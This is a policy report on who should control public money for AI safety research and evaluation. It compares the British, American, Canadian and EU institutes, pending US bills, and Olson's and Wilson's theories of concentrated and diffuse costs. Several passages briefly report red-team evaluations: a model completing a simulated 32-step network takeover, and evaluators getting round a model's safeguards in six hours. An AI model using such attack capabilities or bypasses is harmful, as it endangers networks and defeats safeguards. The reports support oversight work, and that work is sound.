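# Who should direct public funding for AI safety research and evaluation

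## What does public money for AI safety pay for, and what does it mean to direct it?

Several governments now spend public money on making advanced AI systems safer. Public money here means money that a state raises by tax or compulsory charge and spends under public authority. Some of it goes to safety research, which tries to make AI systems reliable, secure and controllable and to limit the harm they do. Some goes to evaluation, which means testing an AI system, or the safety practices of the company behind it, to find out what risks they pose. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) funds research and runs tests. Its nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. Most of the tests concern the work of frontier developers, the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic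 and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable models.

Deciding who should direct this money is hard, mostly because different people provide it, understand the AI systems, and would suffer if a system went badly wrong.

### Research and evaluation

In February 2026 AISI announced 60 grants from the Alignment Project, a fund for research on building AI that follows human intent and stays under human control. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but trainers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions a training run will settle on. The Stanford team is testing a method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. They want to know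 whether it works at a meaningful scale, and whether the extra predictability lets a trainer steer a model towards safer solutions. The research doesn't depend on one company's product, and if the method works and the team publishes it, any developer can use it without asking permission.

An evaluation produces knowledge about one particular system. AISI tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, could attack computer networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network in which the attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty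 for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to say whether the model could break into a well-defended network. These results help in deciding what to do about Mythos Preview, but they are much less useful for assessing the risks of its successor.

Evaluation also needs the developer's cooperation. Anthropic let only a small group use Mythos Preview, according to the technology news site The Decoder, so an outsider could hardly have run those ten attempts without the company's consent. In the United States, CAISI's agreements with developers allow it to test models before release, according to NIST, the federal standards agency. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations when NIST wrote this. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, ExecutiveGov reports. Ordinary customers cannot get these versions. When the arrangement fails, the evaluation is incomplete.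 AISI found a way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, and OpenAI then updated them, but AISI could not check how well the final version held up because of a configuration issue in the deployed model.

The two kinds of work overlap somewhat. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. An evaluator can run such a model without permission, but cannot learn from the weights alone how the developer trained it. CAISI assessed one of these models, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Evaluation methods can also be shared, like research, so designing a test can be research even if running it on a named model is evaluation. AISI, for example, gives away testing software, including Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow what an AI agent did.

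### Why companies buy too little of both

Safety research is close to a textbook public good, meaning something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can keep others from using. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) give a stable climate as an example in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They point out that a company that pays for safety bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its competitors, so each company has a reason to let another go first, which economists call free-riding.

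Companies have commercial reasons to fund some of this work, since a model that ignores its instructions is hard to sell. The argument for public funding is that they fund too little and leave out work with no near-term product, especially exploratory research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether compulsory insurance could get insurers or AI firms to pay jointly for safety research. It finds that public grants would still be essential, because an insurer has no reason to fund a speculative technique that has no bearing on the products it covers. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranks research priorities in AI reliability and security. It distinguishes areas where $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvement from important areas where progress would be slower, such as supply chain security. It recommends public money for both, and suggests that the slower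 areas may need the large, long commitments that usually only governments make.

It is less obvious that evaluation is a public good, since a test result concerns one firm's product. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that a good test becomes one once everybody relies on it as a yardstick. In their model, $B$ is the validity of a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), meaning how closely scores track what a system can really do. Investment $I$ raises $B$, society gains $V(B)$, and the work costs $C(I)$. A planner who cared about everyone would keep investing until the last pound brought in a pound of benefit:

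$$V'(B)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I).$$

A private producer collects only a fraction $\alpha$ of the benefit, with $\alpha < 1$, and so stops where

$$\alpha V'(B)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I),$$

which happens at a lower level of investment. To put invented numbers on it, suppose another £1 million spent on a test would be worth £3 million to everyone who relies on the scores. A producer who can collect a quarter of that gains £750,000 and keeps its million. The model assumes $\alpha < 1$ and does not measure it, so what it gives is the direction of the shortfall and not its size.

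Esposito and Zhang add that the cost recurs. As models improve, they all pass the easy items, which are then no longer useful for comparing models, and only scarce experts can write the hard replacements. On one recruitment platform, the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. A government that pays once for a good set of tests will find them no longer useful a few model generations later.

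Harm to outsiders is a separate reason for the shortfall. When somebody uses an AI system to make sexual images of a real person without her consent, most of the cost falls on a woman who was never the developer's customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this as a typical market failure, and notes that a firm which delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. The effect need not be the same for every firm in the chain. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one supplier of a language model selling to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier may invest too little, because others keep part of the gain from its effort. This is theory, but it suggests looking for the gap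 at the frontier developers first. (Harm to outsiders is also just as good an argument for making developers liable, or charging them, as for spending taxpayers' money.)

Developers also know things about their systems that others can't check. Most outside evaluations have given the evaluators no access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that access in general still depends on the developer's discretion. Customers who can't tell a severe test from a gentle one won't pay extra for the severe one, so the developer has little commercial reason to commission it. Public money can pay for an evaluator with no commercial ties to the developer, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts that independence among the main strengths of third-party work. But the evaluator still needs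 access to the model and the developer's permission, and a bigger budget doesn't secure either.

### Five decisions about £10 million

Directing public money involves five decisions: how to raise it, how much to spend, what to spend it on, who receives it, and what happens to the results. An example programme from an invented country shows how separate these decisions can be.

Parliament makes the first decision. It passes a law under which frontier developers pay a yearly charge worth £5 million, and it intends to add £7 million from general taxation. In a tight year, the finance minister, who has no view on AI, cuts the tax share to £5 million, and parliament passes an appropriation (its permission for a public body to spend a stated sum) of £10 million. The programme loses a sixth of its expected budget, even though the law on raising the money has not changed.

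A council of scientists sets the priorities at arm's length from ministers, who cannot choose individual projects. The council puts £6 million into research on monitoring AI agents and £4 million into testing whether models can hack. It turns down a plan to study AI-assisted fraud, which currently hurts many more people. In doing so, the council makes a judgement about whose losses matter and how soon, as well as a scientific one. Later reviewers can't reverse that judgement, because they see only proposals about monitoring. The real Alignment Project had to make similar choices. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave applicants two priority questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions that they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them.

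Two more groups choose the recipients. Outside reviewers pick twelve research teams, which get £500,000 each, and civil servants hire two testing firms for £2 million each. This stage involves a lot of discretion. In its first round, the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so whoever drew up the shortlist rejected most applications before the expert reviewers read a full proposal.

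Some months later, one of the testing firms finds that an unreleased model can take over a small company's network without help. The head of the agency wants to publish the finding. The developer, which lent the model on condition that it could comment first, asks her to leave out the details, and she agrees to publish a shorter version. In the invented country, a regulator that had no part in the programme can order a delay to the model's release. Without that regulator, the developer would decide whether to delay, however good the evaluation was.

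### Paying and deciding

Taxpayers and developers each paid half of that £10 million, and neither group chose any of the projects. One developer gained influence over the published results by lending a model. A developer that had paid nothing could have gained the same influence that way, or could have refused to lend its model and so prevented the model from being tested, whatever the council's priorities were.

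Funders can have a say in how their money is spent. Governments, companies and charities fund the Alignment Project together, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total, about a fifth. Under the rules in AISI's *How to apply*, full applications go to a panel that is independent of the experts who helped applicants improve them, and each funder can also review and score applications by its own criteria. A company that contributes can therefore have a say in who receives funding, though the rules don't show how often any company has done so or for what purpose.

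In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction within evaluation, between authority over design (what to test and how to score it) and authority over infrastructure (computing power, data, funding and access to models). In a 2025 international exercise on testing AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that authority over design without authority over infrastructure never brought more than partial independence. Some of that result follows from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to continue without a provider's approval, but it is still a useful warning against equating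 a seat on a committee with control.

### Three candidates, and two ways to go wrong

Taxpayers, acting through their elected representatives, have the most direct claim because they supply the money, live with the consequences if the work is bad, and can vote out the people who spend it. The case for public bodies (ministries, research councils and regulators) is that they can hire people who understand the work and have no product of their own to protect. The regulated firms can argue that nobody knows the systems better, and that a firm that has to pay for oversight has a strong reason to notice waste. Each of these is a decent argument for giving that group some of the five decisions, but giving it all five would need further justification.

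Delegating a decision creates what economists call an agency problem. One party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) that has its own aims and knows more about what it is doing. Public research funding involves a chain of these relationships: voters rely on parliament, parliament on a minister, the minister on an agency, the agency on a review panel, and the panel on a laboratory. Even if everyone is honest, the money can end up serving aims other than the voters'. A grant officer, for example, may prefer low-risk projects that reliably produce a paper. If a risky project fails, voters have no good way to tell whether the cause was bad luck or bad work.

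The usual remedy is to require the agent to report and to withhold money until it does. The Alignment Project pays its grant holders monthly in arrears, against milestones, and its own team reviews their final reports. This is a check on the laboratories, but it does little to show whether AISI picked the right ones, because the reviewers belong to the programme that picked them.

An agent can also drift through capture, in which outsiders steer a public body towards the interests of those it oversees or funds. It rarely requires bribery. Adan and colleagues use the term "structural capture" for researchers who depend on industry's infrastructure and feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them their access, even if no one threatens them. A public evaluator is in much the same position if it needs next year's model from the company it is testing this year. In Esposito and Zhang's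 model, a firm gains more from influencing a test's design when the score has greater consequences. A government that ties legal consequences to an evaluation therefore also gives firms more to gain from distorting it.

Firms are not the only ones who can do this. If most of the council in the invented programme study the monitoring of AI agents, it is not surprising that monitoring got £6 million. But excluding everyone with a stake in the funding doesn't work well either, because they are often the people who understand the subject. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It would struggle to judge what those companies build without such people, but it is also testing companies where its staff have former colleagues and may work in future. That is a reason to check whether findings have been softened or tests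 abandoned, but it is not by itself evidence that either has happened.

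## Which government body should hold the budget?

A minister can keep an AI safety budget in her own department or give it to a regulator, a standards institute, a security agency, a research council, or a laboratory that a contractor runs for the state. Whoever holds the budget needs expertise and access to unreleased models. The body should be independent enough of ministers and firms to publish findings they dislike, but it also has to answer to somebody when it spends badly. Some of these requirements conflict. For instance, if ministers can't direct a research council, voters can't easily change how it spends the money.

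### Who decides in Britain, the United States, Canada and the EU

| Decision | UK | US | Canada | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to raise the money | Taxation | Taxation | Taxation | The EU budget, mostly from member states |
| How much to spend | The Treasury proposes, Parliament approves | Congress | The cabinet proposes, Parliament approves | The Council and the European Parliament |
| What to spend it on | The science ministry and AISI | The Department of Commerce and CAISI, under instructions from Congress | The innovation ministry; CIFAR for researcher-led work | The Commission, with committees of national officials for research |
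| Who receives it | AISI, with outside reviewers for grants | NIST and CAISI | CIFAR, after peer review; the National Research Council | The Commission and its agencies, with outside reviewers for grants |
| What happens to the results | AISI publishes some; it can't block a release | CAISI reports to Commerce; the White House and Commerce have held back releases | Researchers publish; the institute can't block a release | The AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model |

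AISI is a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no act of Parliament defines its job. Ministers created it in November 2023 by making a four-month-old taskforce permanent, according to the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its outside board only advises. A column in Mint puts the government's 2025 allocation to AISI at £240 million and the annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the chancellor announced a further £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If that covers three years, as the £23 million for the AI Economics Institute in the same package does, AISI's annual budget will rise by £40 million, or about 60 per cent.

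CAISI has far less money than AISI and a longer chain of command. It is part of NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce, and Congress funds both through a yearly act described in the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). For fiscal 2026, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI work, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to the budget tracker Federal Budget IQ. CAISI had received $10 million in each of the two previous years, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports. NIST slides from June 2026 list CAISI's current funding as $11 million and the fiscal 2027 request as $28 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from about $844 million to $729 million. AISI's annual budget in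 pounds is more than six times CAISI's in dollars, and converting to a single currency makes the gap larger.

Canada's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 within the federal innovation ministry, with a budget of C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a research charity, runs the researcher-led programme, while the National Research Council, a government laboratory, works on problems that the government sets. A minister can therefore decide that Canada should study AI safety without choosing which academics do the research.

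The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the four testers with its own power to compel providers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information about a general-purpose model, test the model, fine the provider and, ultimately, order the model off the market. Those powers took effect in August 2026. The office has had to buy some of its expertise, for instance through a 2025 tender worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety. Most EU research money comes from a separate programme, Horizon Europe, in which outside experts score the proposals.

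### What ministers changed in 2025

In 2025 the British and US governments each changed the remit of their AI safety institute without needing a new law. Britain had promised in 2023 that its institute would look at every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on threats such as cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. He told it to work on similar security risks, assess foreign AI systems and guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

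Supporters of ministerial control can fairly call this change democratic, because voters had replaced both of the governments that founded the institutes and the new ministers had different priorities. But people who had no part in the decision also lost a possible safeguard. If an AI system rejects a woman's job application because of her sex, she has lost a public body that might have tested for that bias, and no member of Parliament had to vote for the change. The loss was also hard to notice because AISI kept its staff and most of its work.

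AISI received its largest allocations after its mission was narrowed. It's plausible that a finance ministry finds security easier to fund than safety. If so, a director who wants a bigger budget has a reason to accept a narrower mission, even if no minister insists on it.

A statute would make such changes harder. Under H.R. 9363, the House bill to put CAISI into law, a future secretary would need Congress's approval to abolish the centre or rewrite its duties. The bill would also lock in its drafters' priorities. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), it would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

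### The Alan Turing Institute and the Haldane principle

Britain has traditionally used research councils to protect research funding from meddling by ministers. Under the Haldane principle, researchers judge individual proposals, but ministers still decide how much to spend on research and broadly what for. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 put a version of this principle into law for UK Research and Innovation, the councils' parent body.

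The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, had little protection from ministerial pressure, even though it is a charity with its own trustees and received its 2024 award of £100 million over five years from a research council. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to its chair asking the institute to focus on defence and national security and to appoint leaders with experience in those fields. He warned that the government could review its longer-term funding the next year. In September the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced that she would step down.

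Kyle didn't choose a project, so it's hard to argue that he broke the 2017 act. But he told the institute what its purpose was and what sort of people should run it, which matters more than any one grant. The trustees were legally free to refuse, but they depended on a single funder. Ministers can reasonably reply that a national institute spends the nation's money and taxpayers needn't fund whatever its trustees prefer, but I don't think that resolves the problem.

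If a researcher loses her funding after such a letter, neither she nor the public can tell whether reviewers found her work weak or a minister found it irrelevant.

A council still has the best claim to choose safety research projects. Its reviewers can judge whether a new training method is worth testing, and ministers gain little from picking one laboratory over another. But a council is badly suited to evaluation, because peer review takes months and a tester may have only a few weeks with a model before its release. A developer also has little reason to hand an unreleased model to a body that mainly gives grants to universities.

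### Britain's access to American models

AISI gets models before their release under voluntary agreements with developers, The Indian Express reports. In September 2026 AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had not had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had made available only to a set of American organisations. Later that month it emerged that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had reviewed them, according to *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and quotes an unnamed US official who called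 this "our policy with every new frontier model".

AISI kept some of its access. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and in October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that it was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list the others or say whether they included Anthropic's newest models. Asked how long the access would last, he replied that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about whether it would be permanent.

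The best-funded government tester in the world thus depended on a decision in Washington, and moving its budget to another British body would not have helped. Even a regulator has limited power, because keeping an untested model off the British market doesn't threaten a company that isn't offering the model there. The EU's AI Office has much the same problem, since the AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market.

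The October recovery does count in favour of a unit inside a ministry. Narayan attributed his confidence to conversations with the US government, and a minister can have those conversations in a way that a research council or a charity can't.

### Commerce or the National Security Agency?

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed federal agencies to design a framework for early access to powerful new AI models. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not create a mandatory licence.

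The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. On 12 June the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the wider launch followed government approval in July. The administration finished the framework in August and kept it secret. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the president, and its fears of favouritism concern what could happen. It concedes that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. But the sequence of events is enough to make a developer hesitate to refuse a request, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether test results determined who could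 release what.

Several proposals in Congress would replace this with law. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would establish CAISI within Commerce under a director appointed by the secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office. CAISI would write voluntary standards, evaluate AI systems, and license independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would audit large developers. The draft authorises $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, plus fees, and lets CAISI pay critical experts above the normal federal scale. Mollenkamp reports in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* that CAISI's authorities would expire after three years.

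An authorisation of $100 million only permits later funding, so CAISI would get nothing until Congress passed an appropriation. The proposed amount also shrank. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft was split into 11 bills because it could have gone to as many as eight House committees. The House science committee unanimously approved the CAISI bill, H.R. 9363, on 25 June, with $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on how many critical experts CAISI could hire.

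The American AI Security Act would assign testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. The Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the NSA and the Defense Department. Developers would then have to give the NSA access to a model before releasing it, along with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by 30, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

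Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. That is a good argument against leaving everything to private auditors, but it doesn't favour the NSA over CAISI, since Congress could pay for cleared staff at either. The better argument for the NSA is that it already has people who know how to break into computer networks. It would also have a legal right to the model, so it wouldn't need a developer's goodwill to see its next model.

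One drawback is that a security agency keeps many of its findings secret, for good reasons, so other developers can't learn from weaknesses it doesn't disclose. Voters can't judge the work either, and have to rely on the few legislators with access to it. The bill's list of dangers also leaves out fraud and discrimination. The NSA has its own interest in the results, because it spies on foreign computers and could use a model that finds unknown software flaws. Moving the testing out of Commerce would therefore replace the commercial conflict of interest with an intelligence one.

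### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). To enact a law, they still need either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority, which they don't have, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026). None of these bills had become law by the start of December. Obernolte hopes to pass the summer's text before the new Congress sits on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Bills that miss that date lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

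The partnership behind the draft is also in doubt. The draft's safety rules for developers became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is now rewriting the act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that she published an outline on 19 November that would let states keep stricter laws, but had not released bill text a week later. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system to be slowed or shut down. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two more options, a testing process under NIST from Senator Mark Warner and an independent AI safety agency from Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed.

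Committee jurisdiction, as well as merit, influences which of these bodies legislators choose. The CAISI bill went to the science committee, the NSA bill to the commerce and intelligence committees, and Lieu's bill to the homeland security committee. Each committee would oversee the body its bill strengthens. Some incoming chairs have already lobbied against a single House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

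In the meantime, the yearly appropriation may matter more than any of these bills. Congress can raise CAISI's $10 million or attach conditions to it without deciding which body should permanently run testing. The same act funds the rest of the Commerce Department and the Justice Department, so a president who dislikes the conditions has to weigh them against that funding.

### A laboratory run by a contractor

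Pay is the most practical objection to putting any of this inside government. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that government struggles to recruit testers who could easily earn more in industry. He wanted experts to come to government for "tours of duty". The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most federal employees, and that senior researchers earn five times the cap or more.

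The Federation proposes a federally funded research and development centre, a laboratory that the government pays for and an outside organisation manages. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs, is one example. The government sponsor sets the objectives, and the laboratory chooses projects to meet them and pays salaries closer to industry's. A small version for AI might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The Federation compares a full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and $130 million a year. CAISI's current budget would not cover even the small version.

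This arrangement resembles the Haldane principle, except that the laboratory can also run urgent evaluations. The arrangement has known weaknesses. The Department of Energy tightened oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, and this drew complaints of micromanagement. Critics have also questioned whether agencies look hard enough at alternatives before renewing these contracts, and some laboratories have drifted beyond their original purpose. Setting up a new laboratory takes about 18 months, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

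Having a contractor run the laboratory gives it some distance from ministers' daily instructions, but the sponsor still controls the contract and the objectives. In the Federation's proposal, the sponsor would be Commerce, and the objectives would include promoting American AI products abroad as well as finding their security risks. The contractor would employ the staff, but their work would still serve a department with an interest in the products' sales.

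### When one department promotes and tests AI

CAISI already has a conflict between testing AI and promoting the industry. NIST's plan justifies the rise in CAISI's funding to $28 million as a way to "accelerate AI innovation, global adoption of American AI" and American dominance over foreign competitors. In Britain, the package that gives AISI £120 million also gives £60 million to a fund that invests in British AI companies. On the day in February 2025 when Kyle renamed AISI, his department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. The department was then a prospective customer of a company whose models it was testing.

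This can matter even if nobody suppresses a report. An official can ask for one more check, or suggest that a finding would be clearer if published after a trade visit, and the delay looks like ordinary caution. The argument rests more on incentives than on a documented case at either institute, but outsiders would struggle to spot such a case.

Congress faced this conflict of interest with nuclear power, because the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and licensed them. In 1974, Congress voted to abolish the commission, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development work to another agency. An AI equivalent would take testing away from the departments that promote the industry.

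Opponents of separating AI testing from AI promotion argue that testers would lose access and expertise. A ministry on good terms with developers can ask them for more than an unfamiliar agency can. Experts are also scarce, and if a $10 million centre were split, neither half could hire many. This argument is strong for AISI and CAISI as they stand, but it depends on access being voluntary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission didn't need a utility's goodwill to inspect a reactor, because the utility couldn't operate without a licence. If Congress gave testers a legal right to see models before release, most of the concern about access would disappear, and the concern about expertise would become a question of whether there was enough money to hire experts. The EU's AI Office already has legal powers, so the Commission would risk less by separating it from the officials who promote European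 AI.

Where developers still choose whether to give testers access to their models, a legislature could make a more modest change. It could leave the testers in their department but write the institute's mission into law, so that the minister no longer sets it, and let the director publish findings without the minister's consent. This would not require a second team of experts. It might still reduce access somewhat, because a developer that relies on a friendly minister to soften bad news would have less reason to share its next model.

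## Why does it matter that the costs are spread thinly?

A cost is diffuse when so many people share it that each bears little and has little reason to contest it. People who bear diffuse costs tend to lose arguments to people who bear concentrated ones, even when the diffuse costs are larger in total. For example, hardly anyone will write to a member of Parliament about whether AISI's director can publish a test result without the minister's consent, but a developer whose model AISI is testing may well hire somebody to raise the issue. The developer has far more at stake in this decision than any single member of the public, even if it cares no more about AI safety.

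### Why large groups stay quiet

The standard explanation comes from the American economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people in a large group usually won't band together to pursue a common interest, even if they all agree on the goal and would gain from reaching it. Many political scientists before him had assumed that they would. Olson's reasoning was that each member can see that her own effort would make no noticeable difference, and that she will enjoy the result anyway if others do the work.

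Large groups organise when someone can force members to contribute, or when the organisation offers them something outsiders can't get. The American Medical Association gave its members technical journals and help with malpractice suits, and Olson treats its lobbying power as a by-product of those services. Taxpayers have no such association, and he lists them among the "forgotten groups" that suffer in silence.

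Small groups are different because one member may gain enough from the common goal to pay for it alone, which makes the group what Olson calls "privileged". Many industries come close. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. A small industry can therefore win a tax loophole at the expense of millions of taxpayers. Olson argues that business has an advantage on narrow questions that matter a great deal to one industry, but that business as a whole is poorly organised and has no special advantage on broad national questions. The design of an AI safety test is one of these narrow questions.

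### £120 million divided two ways

Suppose the British government wants £120 million for one year of safety work, the sum the chancellor announced for AISI in October 2026. It can raise the money from all of the UK's roughly 69 million residents, or from six frontier developers in equal shares.

| | Each resident | Each of six firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the £120 million | £1.74 | £20 million |
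| Gain from halving the charge | 87p | £10 million |
| Value of a 10-point better chance of halving it | 9p | £1 million |
| Gain from halving the charge, whole group | £60 million | £60 million |

Lobbying is worth its cost $c$ to someone who would gain $g$ from success if

$$c < \Delta p \times g,$$

where $\Delta p$ is the amount by which the lobbying raises the chance of success. If a campaign would raise the chance of halving the charge from 20 to 30 per cent, one firm could sensibly spend up to £1 million on it. At a price of £600,000, the firm would run the campaign even if the other five contributed nothing. All six together could justify £6 million.

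The same campaign is worth 9p to a resident, and her letter to a minister would raise the chance of success by far less than ten points. Public Affairs Council's *How Small Lobby Groups Defeat Larger Rivals* applies this reasoning to farm subsidies, using a model by the economist David Levine. Taxpayers won't give up a day to save a few dollars, while a farmer stands to gain much more. Both groups in the table have £60 million at stake, so the difference between them comes entirely from how many people share it.

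Losing £1.74 does nobody much harm, but residents have a bigger interest in what the money buys. Suppose a well-chosen programme would spare each resident an average of £50 of harm and a badly chosen one would spare them nothing. The choice would then be worth £3.45 billion to residents as a group. But £50 is too little to justify the time it would take one person to learn which tests are any good, so firms with £60 million at stake could get their way even though residents together have more than fifty times as much at stake.

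Olson allows an exception when the benefit is enormous, since even a tiny share of it could be worth more to one person than the time and money they put in. He had utopian movements in mind, though he doubted that this was the best explanation for them. The exception may still help explain why some people who think AI could kill everyone campaign about it unpaid.

### Wilson's four combinations

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classed costs and benefits as either concentrated or diffuse. This gives four combinations, and he expected a different kind of politics from each. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of the book, sets out the four combinations. This report adds the AI cases.

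| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs diffuse** | Client politics: tax-funded testing that spares developers an expense | Majoritarian politics: tax-funded research that anyone can use |
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest group politics: a levy on developers that pays private evaluators | Entrepreneurial politics: a levy on developers that pays for public safety work |

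Tax-funded research costs everyone a little and, if it works, helps everyone a little. No lobby has much reason to fight it or to demand it, so its total budget depends mostly on what politicians think the public wants. A laboratory that might receive £500,000, however, has a concentrated stake in the programme's priorities, so the programme can move from majoritarian to client politics once somebody has to choose who receives the grants.

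Testing falls under client politics if developers would otherwise have to pay for it. Suppose the law requires a cyber attack test before release, and a public body runs it for free. The public gains from the result, but the savings go to a few firms, which have good reason to defend the budget. These firms also have reason to prefer tests that replace their own work over tests that might delay a release.

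A levy (a compulsory charge on a defined group of firms) has organised opponents but unorganised beneficiaries, so it usually needs a political entrepreneur, somebody who builds a career or a campaign by speaking for people who haven't organised. If the levy pays private evaluators, they will become a second concentrated group and lobby to keep it, whether or not their tests are useful.

Peter Schuck, another reviewer of Wilson's book, objected that often nobody knows who will bear the costs or get the benefits. AI is a good example, because a test that looks like a burden on developers could become a benefit if customers come to demand it. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on political analysis, raises the separate problem that politics itself determines who bears the costs, so the chapter sorts policies by which side has organised.

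Wilson himself thought simple theories of capture explained too little. He was struck by how defensive agencies were and how much they feared catastrophe and ridicule. In DeLong's example, an official who approves drugs fears approving a harmful one more than she fears the deaths a delay might cause. An AI tester could similarly fear clearing a model that then causes a disaster, and that fear would work against the developers' influence.

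### Who finally bears a levy

The firm that pays a levy doesn't necessarily bear the whole cost. Its shareholders bear some of it if the firm accepts lower profits, its staff if it holds down pay or hires fewer people, and its customers if it raises prices.

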